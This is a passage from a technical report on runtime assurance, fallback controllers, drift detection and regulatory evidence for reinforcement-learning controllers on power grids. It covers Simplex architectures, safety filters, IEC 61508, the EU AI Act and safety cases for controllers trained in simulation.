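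In the original Simplex design, once the fallback takes over, it keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it. Damare's monitor returns control only if the barrier, at its present rate of change, would stay positive for several more periods, which reduces rapid switching back and forth.

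It may be impossible to prove the fallback safe if it is itself complicated. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, or software-controlled machines), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks during operation. The general idea is to always keep a recently computed safe plan that the system can revert to. On a grid, computing that plan would again require an accurate model.

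### The protection has a reality gap too

A filter with a threshold of 0.98 leaves a margin of about 2% for error. If its model underestimates a line's flow by 5%, an action with a predicted loading of 0.97 produces an actual loading of 1.02. The danger is greater if the policy trained on the same model, because the filter will approve actions that depend on that model's errors.

Model error can even make a filter's correction harmful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that a mismatched model can make a filter correct actions in an inconsistent direction. On a grid, if a breaker is open but the model treats it as closed, the filter might raise one generator's output to relieve a line and instead send more power through it.

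The monitor in a Simplex system has a similar problem. Suppose the voltage is rising at rate *r*, the fallback takes τ seconds to have any effect, and it then slows the rise at a constant rate *b*. To stay below the limit, the monitor must switch at or below

$$V_{\text{switch}} = V_{\max} - r\tau - \frac{r^2}{2b}$$

With *r* = 0.004 per unit per second, τ = 2 seconds and *b* = 0.002 per unit per second squared, the monitor must switch to the fallback when the voltage reaches 1.038 to keep it from exceeding 1.05. If the real delay is four seconds, switching at 1.038 is too late and the voltage peaks at 1.058, even though the fallback works as designed.

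Protection during operation depends on earlier testing. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the monitor takes its thresholds and known failure modes from testing, and its safety constraints from verification. The monitor will therefore miss any delay that the tests missed.

### A grid has no safe "off" state

Operators can stop many machines when something goes wrong, but a grid has to keep supplying its customers, and shutting it down is the accident to be prevented. Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* reports that restoring supply after the Iberian blackout took around 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

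Switching off a single controller can also be harmful. In the feeder example at the start of this report, an inverter's reactive power held the voltage at 0.961, and without it the voltage was 0.940, outside the band. Freezing the inverter at its last setting is no safer, because on a sunny afternoon, when customers no longer need that reactive power and solar power flows back towards the substation, the voltage reaches 1.072. A fallback for this feeder therefore has to keep controlling the voltage.

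Switching from the learned policy to the fallback can disturb the grid. If the policy has set the inverter's reactive power output to 0.5 and the fallback sets it to 0.1, the voltage immediately drops by about 0.016. Engineers can spread the change over ten steps, but the bad policy then keeps partial control for longer. The risk grows if many feeders use the same monitor and threshold, since one disturbance could switch them all at once.

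The policy may also have used up resources the fallback needs. Suppose a feeder needs 3 megawatt-hours from its battery to get through the evening peak, and the policy sells all the stored energy in the afternoon. The sales break no voltage or line limit, so a filter that checks only one step ahead allows them all. By the time the monitor reacts, the fallback has an empty battery. The monitor would have to protect the evening reserve as well as the present voltage.

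The events in Spain show how protective actions can work against each other. According to ENTSO-E, measures that damped the grid's oscillations also raised its voltage, though not beyond the operating range. Protection systems then disconnected generators, which raised the voltage further. Some generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 kV, the upper limit for normal operation. Automatic disconnection of customers started as planned but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. At 12:32, about 42% of the capacity of the reactors that could have lowered the voltage was still unconnected, and staff could not connect it by hand quickly enough.

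### Controllers that are safe only one at a time

Suppose five solar plants on a feeder all measure 1.04 per unit, and each can lower the voltage by 0.02. Each plant's filter predicts the voltage as if the other four will do nothing, gets 1.02 and approves the action. Together the plants lower the voltage to 0.94. Each plant stayed within its own limits, and a perfect model of the feeder at every plant would not have prevented the drop, because no filter had information about what the other plants were about to do.

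A single check can cover several learned controllers. In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) trained controllers for three power-electronic devices that move power between the phases of a simulated 123-bus feeder. A central classifier checks the three proposed actions together. If it predicts a violation of the grid's limits, a second set of policies supplies corrected actions. The guarantees are probabilistic, and the classifier was trained on the simulation, so it would need testing on a real feeder just as the policies would. A central check also depends on communication between the devices, so each device needs a safe local rule for when the connection fails.

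### Simpler checks, wider margins and slower decisions

Engineers can answer many of these objections by making the protection simpler. A rule that blocks any further tap increase while the measured voltage is above 1.03 needs no line data and can't be affected by a model's errors. But it depends on the meter and reacts only after the voltage has risen.

Wider margins also help. With a threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.98, a line's real loading can exceed the prediction by 11% before it breaks the limit. However, the lower threshold makes another 8% of the line's capacity unavailable, even when the model is right.

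The most convincing answer is to give the policy only slow, supervisory decisions. It might choose a feeder's target voltage and change it by at most 0.005 every five minutes, while conventional controllers make the fast adjustments. Moving the target from 1.00 to 1.05 would then take ten wrong decisions in a row, over 50 minutes. If the policy fails, the conventional controllers continue with a standard target, so there is almost no handover to manage. The cooling trials described earlier mostly worked like this. But such a policy can't help in an emergency that lasts eight seconds, which rules out some of the uses researchers have proposed for learned control on the grid.

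### Detecting drift

Protection that is adequate at first may become inadequate over time because of *drift*, a growing mismatch between the conditions a policy trained for and those it now meets. CISA recommends logging the AI system's inputs and outputs and setting operating bounds that reveal drift. Engineers can watch for unfamiliar inputs, for growing differences between predicted and measured voltages, and for more frequent vetoes or switches to the fallback.

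A standard method for detecting small, lasting changes is the *cumulative sum*. Let *e* be the latest prediction error, divided by its normal standard deviation. After each reading, the software updates

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + e_k - 0.5)$$

and raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold. Ordinary errors cancel out and *S* keeps returning to zero, while a lasting upward shift makes it climb. A second sum watches for downward shifts. With a reading every five minutes and independent, normally distributed errors, one such sum performs roughly like this:

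| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 days | 52 minutes |
| 8 | 66 days | 82 minutes |

The higher threshold is better here because it removes most of the false alarms and adds only half an hour of delay, but each feeder would still have five or six false alarms a year. If real drift happens once a year, only about one alarm in six or seven is genuine. In practice, errors also tend to persist from one reading to the next, which makes false alarms more common. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary downtime, so the first response to an alarm should cause little disruption and be reversible.

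A rising veto rate is also useful evidence. In Malik's outage test, the filter vetoed about 15% of the ordinary policy's actions and 0.1% of the two-level policy's. A low rate is less informative, because a filter that shares the policy's errors won't veto the actions they cause.

### When to retrain and when to withdraw

The right response depends on the cause, and retraining is often the wrong one. An operator could adopt rules like these before deployment:

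| What operators see | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One meter disagrees with its neighbours | Faulty meter | Use a fallback that does not need that meter; repair it; do not retrain |
| Prediction errors grow at several meters | New equipment or changed topology | Use the fallback; correct the model; retrain if the policy fails on the corrected model |
| Vetoes become more frequent | Policy no longer suits the conditions | Narrow its limits; withdraw it if the rate stays high |
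| A measured limit is broken or an oscillation grows | Unknown at first | Withdraw the policy at once and investigate |
| The fallback also performs badly | The grid has changed for both controllers | Operators take over |

Damare and colleagues' system retrains the neural network while the fallback is in control, using either the fallback's actions or simulated results of what the network would have done. Both methods worked about equally well in their simulations. On a public grid, returning the retrained network to service immediately would be hard to justify because it is a new, untested policy. It could first run in shadow mode while the fallback stays in control.

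Staff must also be able to withdraw the learned controller in practice. CISA asks owners to document how staff can bypass or replace an AI system, and to include AI failures in their existing safety and incident procedures. It also warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment manually. A utility could maintain those skills by scheduling regular days without the learned controller, which would also show whether the fallback still works.

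## What evidence do regulators and safety standards ask for?

A company that wants a learned controller to run real equipment has to convince others, such as an assessor, a regulator or, after an accident, a court, that the controller is safe. They have agreed methods for judging conventional safety systems but only partial guidance for policies trained in simulation. None of the documents described below specifies how closely a simulator must match the real grid before its results count as evidence.

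### How engineers certify a conventional safety system

The basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electrical and programmable systems that protect people from harm, such as the emergency shutdown of a boiler. Power stations and industrial plants use it or standards derived from it. Grid operators work mainly to reliability rules such as NERC's, but IEC 61508 shows most clearly what a safety assessor expects:

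1. Engineers list the hazards and estimate how often each would occur and how much harm it would do.
2. They decide how rare each hazard has to become.
3. They specify a *safety function* that achieves this, for example "disconnect the transformer within 0.2 seconds if the voltage exceeds 1.10 per unit".
4. They give the function a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how reliable it has to be.
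5. They build and test it with the methods that the standard recommends for that level, and keep records.
6. Someone independent of the project assesses the result.

If a damaging overvoltage would occur once in 10 years without protection, and the company will accept one in 5,000 years, the protection may fail at most once in every 500 times it has to act. That limit falls within SIL 2, which covers failure rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000.

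That scale applies to functions that rarely have to act. For functions that act continuously, the levels limit dangerous failures per hour. The table uses the rule of three, explained earlier, to show how long a system would have to run without a dangerous failure to demonstrate each limit by testing alone.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Failure-free hours needed | Years on one system |
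|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,425 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,247 |

Even a thousand identical systems would need almost three and a half years to reach the SIL 3 figure.

Hardware wears out at rates that manufacturers can measure, but software fails because someone specified or wrote it wrongly. Assessors therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers developed the system. IEC 61508 recommends methods that prevent or find such mistakes: tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, reviewing the code, analysing it without running it and testing it in stages. For higher safety integrity levels, the standard calls for stricter methods and assessors with greater independence.

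The standard also limits how reliable engineers may assume the plant's day-to-day controller to be. Unless they develop it as a safety system, they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The separate safety functions have to handle dangerous failures at that rate.

### Why learned policies fit badly

An assessor can trace the rule "never raise the tap while the voltage is above 1.03" to a line of conventional code. In a neural network, thousands of numbers jointly determine the response, and no single one implements the rule. The developers wrote a reward and chose a simulator, and training produced the network's behavior without anyone fully specifying what it should do in each state.

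Some standard measures of testing are also uninformative for neural networks. Engineers check how much of a program's code their tests have run, because an untested branch may contain a mistake. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, so a single test can run nearly all of it and still provide almost no evidence of how the network behaves on other inputs.

Retraining also makes it harder to decide what to test again. When an engineer changes one part of a conventional program, analyzing the change can show which other parts need new tests. Retraining can change every parameter in a neural network at once, which can alter how the controller responds even in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining.

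IEC 61508 sorts development tools by the damage their errors can do. A test tool can fail to reveal a mistake, while a compiler, which turns source code into a running program, can introduce one. On a plain reading, a simulator used only for testing belongs with the test tools, but one used for training belongs with the compilers because its errors can end up in the policy. Tool checks show that a simulator works as its manual describes, but not that its data match the real grid.

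### International standards for AI and functional safety

The main international document is TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety. It deals with three arrangements:

- AI inside a safety function;
- conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI;
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

A policy that decides which customers to disconnect in an emergency is an example of the first arrangement, and a voltage policy behind an independent relay is an example of the second. The report also sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can cover them fully, only with additional methods, or not at all.

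TR 5469 contains no binding requirements. The certification company Nemko describes it as informative guidance and a foundation for a successor, TS 22440. As a technical specification, TS 22440 can set requirements, but it ranks below a full international standard. It has three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance part keeps the same three arrangements and also covers how security threats can affect safety. The ISO/IEC project record shows that the comment period on a committee draft of the examples part closed in April 2026.

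### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a *safety component* in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, test it and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, partly because technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that this date will not move if the standards are late again.

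The same regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component. In the legal text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

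It isn't obvious whether a learned voltage controller counts as a safety component. A vendor could sell it as a way to reduce energy losses, which is performance optimisation. But if it failed and pushed a street's voltage far above the limit, it could damage equipment and perhaps start a fire, which is a reason to class it as a safety component whatever the vendor calls it. The answer may depend on whether independent protection would always act before the harm occurred.

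Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system must meet two conditions to count as high-risk, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). It must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the authorities must have designated its user as a critical entity. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at a smaller one that hasn't been designated.

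The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples for electricity:

| Treated as high-risk | Not treated as high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability, load distribution or shutdown | Forecasting demand while other systems handle safety |
| Protecting a site's perimeter | Warning the control room of a likely outage |
| | Forecasting imbalances every 15 minutes, even though an error could affect grid stability |

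None of the electricity examples is a controller that changes voltages or opens breakers by itself. The closest example is from road traffic, where the Commission treats a system that monitors vehicles and adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. By analogy, a learned controller that acts directly on a grid should probably count as high-risk too. It is also hard to tell why some examples are high-risk and others are not. Anomaly detection is high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions, but in another example it is not high-risk when a human operator checks the anomalies.

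The Act requires high-risk systems to be trained and tested on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the setting where the system will work. An assessor could reasonably ask whether simulated data meet this requirement for a particular feeder, but the Act sets no method or tolerance for comparing a simulator with reality. For critical infrastructure, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body.

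### Guidance and rules in the United States

Voluntary guidance published by CISA and its partner agencies in December 2025 recommends testing AI systems in stages. Operators should start on infrastructure built for testing, where crude models let them repeat tests quickly, then move to realistic systems with hardware in the loop. The AI system should enter production, for more tests, only after sufficient testing there. The guidance also recommends that owners keep validating AI models in simulated environments before deployment and set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. It doesn't specify how accurate the simulation has to be or how many tests are sufficient.

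CISA and its partners write that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Small control policies trained by reinforcement learning are a different technology, so that last warning doesn't settle whether they should make such decisions.

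NERC's binding standards do not specifically address learned control. A February 2026 post on the industry site Energy Central notes that nearly all of NERC's security standards predate the spread of generative AI and contain nothing for or against it. The standards still apply to the computers that run AI. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), AI that interacts with control equipment must comply with rules on network boundaries, system security and configuration changes. These rules can help keep an attacker from altering a learned policy, but a policy that complies with them may still be unstable.

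State regulators have decided even less. Mondaq reports that, as of August 2026, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations. Arizona's commission had opened an inquiry and asked electricity, gas and water companies how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. After an accident, a generating company might still face a negligence claim for inadequate testing or validation, and could then have to defend its evidence in court.

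Grid organisations mostly describe AI as an aid to people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents it as a source of real-time recommendations for Texas grid operators. Dziho's presentation for the regional reliability body Texas RE, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls AI a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators.

Dziho also gives a teaching example that shows why an overall score is weak safety evidence. A model predicted which points on a distribution network were at risk of voltage problems, and was right in 84% of 45 test cases. But it missed five of the 21 points that were at risk (24%). The labels came from a single calculated snapshot of the network, with no equipment outages.

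### Where regulators qualify the simulator

Aviation and nuclear power have dealt with part of this problem for decades. In the United States, an airline may use a flight simulator for official pilot training only if the Federal Aviation Administration has qualified it. The airline must show that the simulator reproduces recorded flight data within set tolerances. In a normal climb, for example, the airspeed must be within 3 knots of the recording and the rate of climb within 5% or 100 feet per minute. The airline repeats the tests every year. The highest grade of simulator lets experienced pilots qualify for a new type of aircraft before they have flown it.

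Utilities could copy much of this for a digital twin, including the list of approved uses, the numerical tolerances and the yearly repeat. The rest is harder to transfer. Aircraft makers collect data by flying test aircraft close to their limits, but a utility can't push its customers' voltage close to its limits to collect data. Hundreds of aircraft of one type can share the same data, while every feeder is different. Pilots are also less likely than learned controllers to exploit a simulator's errors, because they don't practise millions of times in search of the highest score.

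Nuclear regulators accept calculations about accidents that nobody could stage in a working reactor, such as a broken cooling pipe. The developer of the model first identifies the physical processes that matter most in the accident. Next come comparisons with experiments, many of them on scaled-down equipment, and an estimate of the remaining uncertainty. A common criterion is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible outcomes stay below a limit. If 59 randomly varied runs all stay below it, they meet the criterion, because

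$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048 < 0.05$$

A utility couldn't simply adopt this number for a feeder controller. A 5% chance of exceeding the limit is tolerable after a pipe break because such a break is very unlikely, but a feeder controller acts all day.

The nuclear rules on model errors would transfer better. The US rule on emergency cooling has long required plant owners to report within 30 days when changes or errors in their model shift the predicted peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing by more than 50°F (28°C), and to propose a schedule for new calculations. A similar rule for a feeder's twin could specify how far a predicted peak voltage may shift before the utility must repeat the controller's tests.

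### A safety case for a transferred controller

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It suits new technology because it doesn't prescribe one method, but it does require someone to write down each claim and defend it. For a policy trained in simulation, the argument could be a chain of five claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | Is there an accepted method? |
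|---|---|---|
| The hazards are known | Hazard analysis, records of past disturbances | Yes for equipment; partly for a policy that may find new ways to fail |
| The twin is accurate for this use | Comparison with measurements, including responses to new actions | Partly; no agreed tolerance for learned control |
| The policy is safe on the twin | Large numbers of tests, searches for rare failures, proofs on small models | Partly; statistical testing is well established, but proofs do not yet cover large grids |
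| The remaining gap is bounded | Limited trials on the real system, margins for model error | No |
| People and software monitor operation | Independent limits, alarms, a tested fallback | Yes for fixed limits and relays; partly for detecting drift |

FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) gives utilities more support for the second claim by approving new rules for the models that planners use. However, a model validated for planning still needs to be validated for control.

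The fourth claim is the weakest. Its evidence consists of margins that depend on a known error, statistical tests that need varied data from the old controller, and short trials that contain few emergencies. An assessor can accept any of these for a low-risk use, but nobody has agreed on a way to turn them into a failure rate of one per 10 million hours.

Doubt about any one claim also weakens the whole argument. If each of the five claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true could be as low as 75%. If the claim about the gap has only a 50% chance, excellent evidence for the other four cannot raise the chance that all five are true above 50%.

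### Who has to re-certify after a change?

A safety case describes the grid, the equipment, the digital twin and the control policy as they were on a particular date, and all four change. Existing rules assign responsibility for some of these changes.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. A vendor could therefore describe in advance how it will retrain a policy and which tests each new version must pass. A utility that substantially modifies a purchased system can legally become its provider. The original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing and validation, according to the amended text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

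A high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the Act until its design changes significantly, although systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a network of the same size on a corrected simulator counts as a significant design change. If it does, an operator might delay a useful correction to avoid the Act's requirements.

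In the United States, the NERC standard CIP-010 requires utilities to record the configuration of important control computers and to authorise changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can update an AI model without changing anything in that record, so the utility's change process may miss the update even though the tool may behave differently afterwards. If the record included the exact version of the learned policy, an update would change the record and need authorisation.

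Neither set of rules deals well with a change in the grid around an unchanged controller. If a new solar plant doubles a feeder's sensitivity to reactive power, the policy's design and software stay the same, but the evidence for its safety is out of date. A utility could divide the work like this:

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | Who should renew it |
|---|---|---|
| New line, plant or switch position | Accuracy of the twin; tests on the old grid | Grid operator |
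| Firmware update | Model of that plant; hardware-in-the-loop tests | Plant owner, with the manufacturer |
| Recalibrated twin | Every test run on the previous version | Whoever maintains the twin |
| Retrained policy | Every test of the old policy | Developer, then the utility and an independent assessor |

A draft NERC guideline for inverter-based plants already includes part of this routine. According to Texas RE's outline, plants would undergo commissioning tests, then model validation and periodic retests.

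The operator can't repeat every test each time a breaker opens. As with safety certificates, it could prepare in advance by approving a list of tested grid configurations that covers most hours of the year. It would switch to the fallback controller in any other configuration.

### Keep it out of safety functions, or approve it in stages?

Many safety engineers would let a learned policy optimise a plant but never give it a safety function. This restriction greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose a utility accepts one damaging overvoltage per feeder in 1,000 years, and an independent relay fails to act once in 1,000 times. The policy can then cause up to one dangerous situation per feeder per year. Three feeder-years without such a situation would give 95% confidence that the policy meets this limit. A test on 12 similar feeders could provide that evidence in three months, though a full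 year would be better because the weather changes. If the policy had to meet the utility's target without the relay, the test would take 3,000 feeder-years.

The argument requires a relay that doesn't share the policy's model or data. It also assumes that disconnection is safe, which is often false on a grid, as the Iberian blackout showed.

Excluding learned control from safety functions also rules out some of its most valuable uses, such as Huang and colleagues' emergency controller, which disconnects customers after a short circuit.

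Supporters of staged approval would give a controller more authority as evidence accumulates. EPRI (2026), a US research institute for the electricity industry, is developing a framework of this kind called SAFERai.power. It will sort uses of AI into tiers, define levels of autonomy and provide templates for evidence from the vendor and the utility. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, and many large utilities among the founding members. Their membership gives the framework a good chance of wide use, but it is not regulatory approval of any controller.

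Staged approval works well when each stage tests the same hazards as the next. If a policy has safely adjusted voltage targets by up to 0.005 per unit for a year, that record is useful evidence for raising the limit to 0.01. It is much weaker evidence about emergency disconnection, because the policy may not have faced an emergency during that year. A long record in shadow mode or as an adviser is even weaker evidence.

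The two positions are therefore fairly close on slow, supervisory control, because an engineer who insists on independent protection can still accept giving the policy more authority in stages. They differ over emergency control, where the policy would itself be the protection and real tests are rare. Before moving from supervisory to emergency control, an operator would need accepted evidence for the claim about the remaining gap between simulation and reality, which a clean record in routine operation does not provide.
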